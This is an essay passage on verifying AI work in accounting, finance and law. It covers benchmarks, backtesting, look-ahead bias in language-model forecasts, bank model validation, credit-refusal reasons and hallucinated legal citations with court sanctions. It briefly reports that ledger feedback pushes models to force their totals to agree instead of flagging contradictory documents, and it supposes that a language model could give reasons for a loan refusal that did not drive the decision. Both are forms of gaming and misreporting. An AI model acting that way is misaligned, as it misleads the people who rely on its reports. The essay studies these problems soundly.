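*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier stage of the work, in which an accountant turns invoices, contracts and bank statements into accounts. A program used human-written rules to generate 710 sets of documents for fictional businesses, and a ledger program calculated the correct accounts. In 230 of the sets, the documents contradicted one another, and the right response was to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet.

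The best of six models got the whole balance sheet right 46% of the time. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, but the kinds of mistake are still informative. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheets were right only 6.7% of the time, but when the researchers fed its entries into the ledger program, 47.3% of the resulting balance sheets were right. The model had often recorded the transactions well enough but added them up wrongly, a mistake that ordinary accounting software would remove.

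Citation errors would be harder to fix with software. In a smaller test with Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents, and stronger citation instructions lowered this by only 1.4 percentage points. This resembles misgrounding in law, although an entry had to cite exactly the expected documents, so leaving out one supporting contract counted as a failure. Two finance professionals independently reviewed 25 of the records. They considered the cited documents acceptable in every case, but gave exactly the same rating only 72% of the time.

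Tumpati and colleagues also tried giving models feedback from the ledger. If a model reported current assets of $48,500 but its entries implied $51,300, the program reported the $2,800 difference and let the model revise once. This raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families. But it also made smaller models 13 to 52 points worse at reporting contradictory documents. A plausible explanation is that the feedback pushes models to make their totals agree even when the documents conflict. Bose's legal verifier, which also sends failed answers back for revision, could have a similar side effect.

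Analysts start from finished accounts, but their work involves more choices. For *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), 52 finance specialists wrote 928 research tasks with rubrics that score each step. One task is to determine whether the software company Dayforce's adjusted operating profit would be overstated if software development costs counted as a real expense. It would be overstated by $90.1 million, because counting those costs reduces the profit from $410.5 million to $320.4 million. Anyone can check the subtraction against the company's filing, but whether to count the expense is the analyst's decision, and the task can be scored only because it specifies that decision. The best of ten systems earned 58.8% of the rubric points.

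Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests similar work with 450 private questions on company filings. Some facts in each rubric are "dealbreakers", and an answer that gets one wrong scores zero. In the final results, dated 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon came first with 65.4%, including partial credit. The best all-pass rate was 55.79%. The leader on Vals AI's legal research test scored 55.77%, but the two tests have different questions and marking rules, so the similar scores don't show that the fields are equally hard. Vals AI has since replaced *Finance Agent v2* with version 2.1.

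The best score was 84.8% for analysing a company's earnings but only 34.5% for building a financial model. This 50-point gap within one field further supports the view that the task matters more than the field. Vals AI reports that models often omit important details that an analyst would include, and that scores fall when a task requires reconciling figures across several documents. In one valuation task, a small model lost marks because its figures were close to the expected values but not close enough.

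### Testing a bank's risk model

Backtesting means running a model or strategy on past data and comparing its output with what happened. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators, introduced the best-known official version in 1996. Each day, a bank's model estimates a loss that the bank's trading should exceed on only 1% of days. If the estimate is $20 million and the bank loses $23 million, that day is a breach. An accurate model should average 2.5 breaches over 250 trading days, roughly a year.

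The Committee sorted the results into three bands. The last two columns of the table give the chance of landing in each band for an accurate model and for one whose limits are so low that breaches happen twice as often as they should. The calculation assumes that breaches are independent.

| Breaches in 250 days | Band | Consequence under the 1996 rules | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
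|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | None | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | The bank normally has to hold more capital | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | The largest increase in capital, and a presumption that the model is at fault | under 0.1% | 3% |

Few tests of professional judgment are as clear as this one, because the set of days is closed, the bank knows each day's result by the evening, and the standard is a rate. These are all the properties that Williams credits for the success of technology-assisted review. Even so, a year of data cannot reliably distinguish the two models in the table, because the bad one stays in the green band 44% of the time.

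The test also counts breaches regardless of size, so a $21 million loss and a $500 million loss each count once. A bank could avoid all breaches by setting a very high limit, but the rules discourage this by requiring it to hold more capital when its limit is higher. The Committee's newer rules calculate capital differently but keep the 250-day test and the same bands.

### Why investment skill is hard to verify

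An investor's skill is much harder to establish than the accuracy of a loss limit. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those yearly returns. A strategy that beats government bonds by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a ratio of 0.5, which would be respectable for an investment fund.

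Over *T* years, random variation in the average return shrinks in proportion to √*T*, so the test statistic for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of *S* is about *S* × √*T*. To reach the usual threshold of 1.96, a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 needs

*T* = (1.96 / 0.5)² ≈ 15 years.

Even 15 years is optimistic, because a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 has only an even chance of passing by then. An 80% chance would take about 31 years. Daily returns don't help much. They give a better estimate of how much returns fluctuate, but the average return over a period depends only on the starting and final prices. A trading firm that makes thousands of small, largely independent bets can have a far higher ratio, and at a ratio of 3 it would have an even chance of passing after about five months.

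These figures apply to one strategy chosen in advance. Suppose an analyst tests 100 worthless strategies on five years of data. Their true ratios are all zero, but the measured ratios vary by luck with a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. The highest of 100 independent random draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best strategy shows a ratio of

2.5 × 0.45 ≈ 1.1.

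An AI agent that tried 10,000 worthless strategies would typically find one with a Sharpe ratio of about 1.7. This is more than twice the ratio of a respectable fund, and it passes the usual significance test. A reader who sees only the winning backtest can't tell that it won by luck, so an honest report has to give the number of strategies tried. A better check is to run the chosen strategy on data that wasn't used to choose it.

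### Models that have read about the past

Language models make such data hard to find. The training data for a model built in 2024 includes news about the markets of 2020 and what happened next. If a researcher asks the model to predict a share price from a 2020 headline, it may reproduce the answer from its training data. Researchers call this look-ahead bias.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) developed a way to measure lookahead bias in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They give a model a company's name and a date, but no news, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can also answer that it doesn't know. The total probability it assigns to "up" and "down" measures how much it seems to remember. For example, on 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only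 the name and the date, Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

The researchers then had the model classify news headlines as good or bad for a company and compared its ratings with the next day's share returns. A one-step improvement in the rating went with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. But the relationship was stronger for companies and dates the model seemed to remember. Each increase of one standard deviation in the memory measure added 0.067 points to that difference, about a third of the original effect. In a second test, which used transcripts of calls with investors to predict companies' capital spending, the increase was about 12% of the original effect.

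The memory measure fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training data ended in December 2023, and the extra accuracy associated with it was no longer detectable in 2024. The second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a measure that is close to zero everywhere can't explain much. A sceptic could also argue that models remember the most heavily reported events, and that headlines about those events are more informative. But more informative headlines can't easily explain why, on the dates the model seemed to remember, its answers predicted returns even when it saw no headline.

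Memory can account for a large part of a backtest's profit. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) searched for prompts that bring out a model's memory of past prices, then reduced that memory's influence on its answers. In a backtest on five very large companies, this cut one model's average return by 67.1%, the biggest correction among five small models. For the three larger models, results barely changed in 2025, which served as the unseen period, as we would expect if the method removes memory and leaves reasoning alone.

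Another error is to test only on companies that still exist, which leaves out those that went bankrupt. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes an earlier study, FINSABER, in which much of the excess return from language models disappeared after the researchers controlled for this error and for look-ahead bias.

The obvious remedies have drawbacks. According to Gao and colleagues, earlier work found that hiding company names or telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent recall. Some researchers train models only on text from before a given date, but this is expensive, and the largest such model that Gao and colleagues mention has only four billion parameters. Testing only on dates after the training data ends removes the bias completely but leaves very little data. With one year of such data, a strategy needs a Sharpe ratio of about 2 to reach significance. A strategy with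 a ratio of 0.5 would need 15 years, and the model behind it would be obsolete long before then.

### Independent validation of bank models

American bank regulators have long expected banks to have their models checked by people who did not build them. A Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7 was the main statement of this expectation from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically. These experts need enough independence to criticise the model and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

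To validate a model under the guidance, reviewers assess whether its design and assumptions make sense, compare its output with real outcomes, for example by backtesting, and keep monitoring it as markets and customers change. When a model relies heavily on expert judgment, comparing its output with outcomes also tests how good that judgment is. Law has no real counterpart to this process. A law firm may test a research tool before buying it, but no regulator expects the firm to keep a separate team with the authority to stop lawyers from using the tool.

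The new guidance is less demanding than this description suggests. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it says supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it alone, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to decide how to control them. So finance, the field with the most developed system for validating models, doesn't yet apply it to language models. The accounting firm KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

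As part of the replacement, the agencies also rescinded a 1997 document on how examiners should assess credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). This did not remove a lender's duty to explain its decisions to customers, which comes from a separate law.

### Whether the reasons for refusing credit are the real ones

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses a consumer's application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The official commentary on the rules says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant.

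In a simple scoring system, the lender adds up points for each factor and refuses anyone below a pass mark. Even then, the commentary accepts more than one way of picking out the main reasons for a refusal. A lender can compare the refused applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 150.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
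|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 75 | 60 |
| Income | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 110 | 155 | 165 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on payment history (by 25 points) when compared with applicants who only just passed, but on income (by 30 points) when compared with all applicants. Both reasons accurately describe the same calculation, but they would lead the applicant to do different things. Lenders usually give several reasons, so a real letter might mention both, but when a scoring system uses dozens of factors, the letter has to leave most of them out.

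Decisions by more complex models are harder to explain because their factors interact. Suppose a model refuses applicants who have both large debts and a short credit history, but accepts those with only one of these problems. Changing either factor would reverse the refusal, so there is no single correct way to divide responsibility between them. If a language model writes the refusal letter after a separate scoring model has made the decision, the letter may give plausible reasons that did not affect the decision.

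The legal realists had the same suspicion about judges' reasons, but a lender's reasons are easier to test. If the letter gives low income as the reason, a reviewer can rerun the model with a higher income and everything else unchanged. If no realistic increase brings the score any closer to the pass mark, income was not a real reason. Nobody can make a judge decide the same case again with one fact changed and no memory of the first hearing.

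This test shows whether the reason given for refusing a loan is genuine, but not whether the refusal was wise. A lender learns within a few years which borrowers failed to repay, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. Doctors have a similar gap with patients they never biopsy.

### Feedback that other people's trading changes

A bank's trading desk gets about 250 daily results a year, while a lawyer may wait a year or more for one judgment. But the judgment usually comes with reasons that show which arguments the court accepted, whereas a day's profit comes with no explanation. As the Sharpe ratio calculation shows, it can take many days of results to separate skill from luck.

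Market feedback can also go out of date because people act on it. If a strategy makes money by buying underpriced shares and other investors copy it, their buying raises the price until the shares are no longer underpriced. In a 2016 study, R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured this effect in 97 patterns that academics had claimed could predict share returns. Returns were 26% lower after the original data ended and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the first figure as an upper limit on how much of the original result was statistical luck, and attribute the further drop to investors who had read the research.

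A successful legal argument tends to become more reliable with use. Once a higher court accepts it, a checker can rely on it for as long as the decision remains good law. A trading strategy can stop working without a ruling to announce it, and its users may need years of losses to be sure that it has.

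## What errors cost and who catches them

Bose's argument for using law as a test case begins with its high stakes. Courts can imprison people, deport them, take their homes or end their rights as parents, and false AI citations have reached such cases. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Weekly Inference*. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

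The stakes in medicine are at least as high as in law, since a wrong dose can kill within hours. Most financial mistakes cost money, which the person at fault can often repay, though a pensioner may not live long enough to rebuild lost savings.

| Work | Serious harm | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears it | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | Loss of liberty, home or the right to stay in a country | Sometimes, on appeal | The client, or a person without a lawyer | The opponent and the judge |
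| Legal advice | The same | Only if the mistake comes to light in time | The person advised | Often nobody |
| Hospital treatment | Death or disability | Often not | The patient | Nurses, pharmacists and other doctors |
| Bank payment or trade | Loss of money | Often, by refund or compensation | The bank, a customer or an investor | A second employee, or whoever reconciles the accounts |

High stakes therefore don't distinguish law from medicine as a test case. Both fields have errors that can do serious harm, such as a wrong filing date or a wrong drug dose, and errors that usually do less, such as a wrong page number or a wrong acne cream.

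Appeals can undo some legal errors. American appeals courts decide questions of law afresh, so they can correct a judge who relied on a repealed statute, but they rarely disturb findings of fact. An appeal can't give back time someone spent in prison while waiting for it.

A missed deadline can rule out even an appeal. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), an Ohio prisoner convicted of murder had 14 days to appeal against a ruling, but the judge mistakenly gave him 17. He filed on the sixteenth day. The US Supreme Court held 5–4 that he was too late. A prisoner who relied on the same wrong date from an AI system would presumably lose the right to appeal too.

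### How opponents and judges catch false citations

In a contested case, the opposing lawyer benefits from finding mistakes in a brief. Medicine and finance have no close equivalent. In a hospital, for example, it is no one's job to prove the doctor wrong before treatment starts.

*Mata v. Avianca* is the standard example. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. The airline asked the court to dismiss his claim because he had sued after a two-year limit. His lawyers replied with the invented cases, including *Varghese*, which supposedly showed that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the court. Judge Castel wrote that "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'," a line that *Bryan Garner on Words* quotes. He fined Mata's lawyers and their firm $5,000 and dismissed the claim as too late.

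An opponent can also catch errors of omission. If a tenant's brief leaves out a decision that favours the landlord, the landlord's lawyer will probably cite it, but that lawyer has no incentive to mention an omitted decision that favours the tenant. American professional rules require lawyers to disclose binding authority that is directly against their client, if they know of it and the other side hasn't cited it. But lawyers don't have to suggest arguments the other side overlooked.

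Lawyers caught citing invented cases sometimes do it again. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a mortgage foreclosure appeal in which the borrower's opening brief cited six cases that didn't exist. After the lender's lawyer discovered this, the borrower's lawyer admitted "a serious error" in a reply brief that cited more invented cases, and the total in the appeal papers reached 23.

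Neither side seems to have reported the other's invented cases in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a legal-fee dispute between a Louisiana lawyer and a Mississippi city. The *Sanctions Order* issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi on 8 June 2026 lists four invented cases in two of the city's filings and two in one of Withers's. Judge Sharion Aycock raised the matter on her own initiative after the court could not find the cases, and the order mentions no complaint from either side about the other's citations.

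On each side, a lead lawyer from another state used AI, and a local lawyer allowed their signature on the filings without checking them. The city's lead lawyer, a partner in a Texas firm, ignored the firm's written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output. Aycock also found that the lawyer knew her research tool was not designed to cover Mississippi law. Withers's lead lawyer said she had not known what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock did not believe her. Two months after apologising at the hearing, the same lawyer filed papers with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case.

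The city's lead lawyer argued that she had stated the law correctly, even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, calling it, in another judge's words, a "stroke of pure luck". If the lawyer was right about the law, the harm from the fake cases was mainly delay and punishment. Aycock cancelled the trial, fined the four lawyers $8,000 in total and removed them all from the case. Both clients then had 60 days to find new lawyers. Aycock warned that she would dismiss Withers's claim if he neither found one nor told the court he would represent himself.

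Errors also burden opponents and courts. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that an Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their false citations. Judges receive no such payment for their time. About 633,000 civil cases were pending in the federal courts in 2025, according to *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson), so a judge may not look up every case in every brief.

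### Where nobody is looking

In much legal work, no opponent looks for mistakes. If a tenant asks a chatbot whether to move out, for example, the landlord's lawyer won't read the answer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts in which Reddit users described taking legal advice from AI. A minority described checking the advice, for example by asking several models or other users, but far more didn't mention checking. Some of those may have checked anyway, and people who post on Reddit may not be typical of those who take legal advice from AI. Still, many of these users had no professional who could have noticed a mistake.

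An opponent may also discover an error too late. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a lawsuit in which an insurer alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. If that is true, she had acted on the advice before the other side could challenge it.

Lawyers for both sides usually read a contract, but they look mainly for terms that could hurt their own client. A clause that is invalid under local law may seem harmless to both sides until they have a dispute years later. In an uncontested lawsuit the defendant never responds, so the court is the only check. Even in *Withers*, a contested case with four lawyers, no check worked except the court's.

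### Errors in judges' own rulings

Judges make these mistakes too. Two federal judges withdrew their opinions after lawyers in the cases pointed out hallucinated citations, according to TechNewsWorld's *Law Firms Grapple With Hallucinated Legal Logic, Shadow AI*. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, criticised both judges in 2025 for publishing the faulty rulings.

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, told Senator Grassley that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order in a case about a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above him, vacated his preliminary injunction against that law and ordered a different judge to take over the case. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson,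 2026) reports that Wingate's orders cited fabricated parties, fabricated quotations and a case that did not exist.

A false citation can also pass from a lawyer to a judge. In May 2026 a California appeal court reversed a judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras*. Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of AI hallucinations in court, lists the case under both "lawyer" and "judge".

More such errors are likely, since Williams cites a survey in which 30% of 112 federal judges said they used AI for legal research. Parties exposed the known errors because they had a reason to read the ruling closely and could complain to a court. A defendant who never responded to a lawsuit would probably not notice an invented case in the judgment.

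### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin's database had 712 cases in late December 2025 and 1,522 at the end of May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by 23 November. The database covers decisions, from dozens of countries, in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. With a few exceptions, it excludes mere allegations. A British list that also includes suspected cases reached 100 in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

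New cases seem to be falling. Charlotin's database lists 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth as of late November. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, but part of it may be due to delays in recording cases. The database held 712 cases at the start of 2026. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, it now has about 940 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of them after the year began. He may also add more cases from recent months later.

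People without lawyers account for most of the entries, including 30 of the 50 most recent when the total stood at 1,522. They are a much smaller share of litigants. They brought 16.8% of federal civil cases in 2025 (not counting prisoners), according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. The same article cites a study in which such plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, mostly before chatbots existed, so it is hard to tell how often an AI error makes them lose a case they would otherwise have won.

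In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn examined the lawyers in 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were solo practices and 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was known in only 34 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, but Westlaw's AI tools did in six and Lexis's in three.

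These figures cover the lawyers who get caught, who may not be the ones who make the most mistakes. Small practices are common in the United States, so we would expect many on any such list. Large firms can also afford staff to check citations before filing. A plaintiff who sues a company often faces well-funded defence lawyers with the time and databases to find an invented case.

The list also can't provide an error rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or one in about 42,000. But the 955 include only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about, and the 40 million include many cases in which nobody used AI or filed a brief.

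Suppose people file 500,000 AI-assisted briefs. If 2% cite an invented case and courts expose a tenth of those, a list of the exposed briefs will have 1,000 entries. It will be just as long if only 0.4% cite one and courts expose half. Nobody could tell from the list which error rate was the true one, though the first is five times the second.

Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, "all things considered". That may be right, but testing it would require checking every citation in a random sample of AI-assisted filings. Researchers have begun to estimate how many such filings there are. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined federal complaints by people without lawyers in civil rights and some other statutory cases. Among recent complaints not written on standard forms, software flagged a net 13.9% as consistent with AI drafting, after allowing for the rate before generative AI. The flagged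 complaints also cited more authorities, which gives each one more chances to contain a false citation.

### The duty to check

American lawyers have a professional duty to check what AI produces. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises them to understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

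New York adopted its own policy, Part 161, in March 2026, effective 1 June. It includes a model rule that individual judges may apply. Under that rule, anyone who uses AI in a filing, including people without lawyers, must understand the tool's limits, review the document carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material. Their signature certifies that they have done so.

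Williams objects that these duties require evidence on failure rates that nobody has, and the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks are not available. Institutions prescribe training, checklists and policies in place of evidence. New York's guidance tells legal aid organisations to establish their own error rates, though they have little money or expertise to do it.

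Williams uses *Withers* as an example because the Texas firm's policy told lawyers to verify but not how much. The case doesn't support the objection well, because the city's lead lawyer verified none of the authorities. Looking each one up would have exposed the invented cases, even if the lawyer knew nothing about error rates. The objection is much stronger for errors of omission, because how long a lawyer should spend looking for missing decisions depends on how often the tool misses them.

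### Whether checking cancels out the time saved

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer in New Zealand, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. Here is an invented example for a brief with 30 citations.

| Step | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
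| Finding and reading authorities | 6 | 0 |
| Writing the first draft | 6 | 1 |
| Reading the 30 cited sources, at ten minutes each | already done | 5 |
| Looking for authorities the draft missed | already done | 3 |
| Correcting the draft | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 11 |

AI would save ten hours without the checking, which takes up eight of them. A faster model would hardly help, because the first draft already takes only an hour. A model that cited more cases could make things worse. With 48 citations instead of 30, checking would take another three hours, and the brief would take an hour longer than writing it by hand. This is a realistic worry, since Liu and colleagues found that newer versions of ChatGPT cite more cases per document.

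Yuvaraj presents the paradox as a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), and the hours above could easily be different. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, criticizes the paper for having no data on how long checking takes and points out that lawyers have always checked other people's work. If a junior lawyer spends 13 hours on the brief and a partner then spends five reading the sources, the total is 18 hours, and the AI route would save seven. A commenter replied that ordinary research doesn't turn up nonexistent cases, which a lawyer can waste a long time looking for.

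The best evidence that the paradox is not universal comes from Worledge and colleagues' study of default judgments, in which reviewers with an AI assistant were faster even though they had to check its work. The paradox is most plausible for open-ended work such as briefs.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because courts have made it more expensive not to. In the same example, suppose a sanction would be as bad for a lawyer as losing 200 hours of work. Eight hours of checking is then in the lawyer's own interest only if skipping it adds more than 4 percentage points to the risk of a sanction. Confirming only that the 30 cases exist might take half an hour, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.25 points. Sanctions therefore give lawyers a strong reason to look up each case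 but a much weaker one to read it. This calculation leaves out the harm to the client.

### Hospitals and banks

According to the same paper, physicians still review AI output because patient safety is at stake. That may be true of the discharge summaries and emergency notes it discusses, but the Utah acne pilot plans to reduce physician review to a 10% sample. Review also doesn't guarantee that anyone catches a mistake. In a 1995 study of two Boston hospitals, David Bates and colleagues examined medication errors that harmed or could have harmed patients. Staff intercepted 48% of the errors made when a doctor ordered the drug, but none of those made when someone gave it to the patient. A prescription typically passes through a pharmacist and a nurse, whereas an injection may have no further check.

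Banks often require a second employee to approve a payment, and they reconcile their accounts afterwards. They have a strong incentive to catch errors when they would bear the loss themselves, but a weaker one when the loss falls on a customer, such as a loan applicant rejected because of a faulty model.

Even the stronger incentive to catch errors doesn't always prevent them. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment. The bank discovered the mistake the next day, and some of the lenders refused to return about $500 million. A federal judge ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022.
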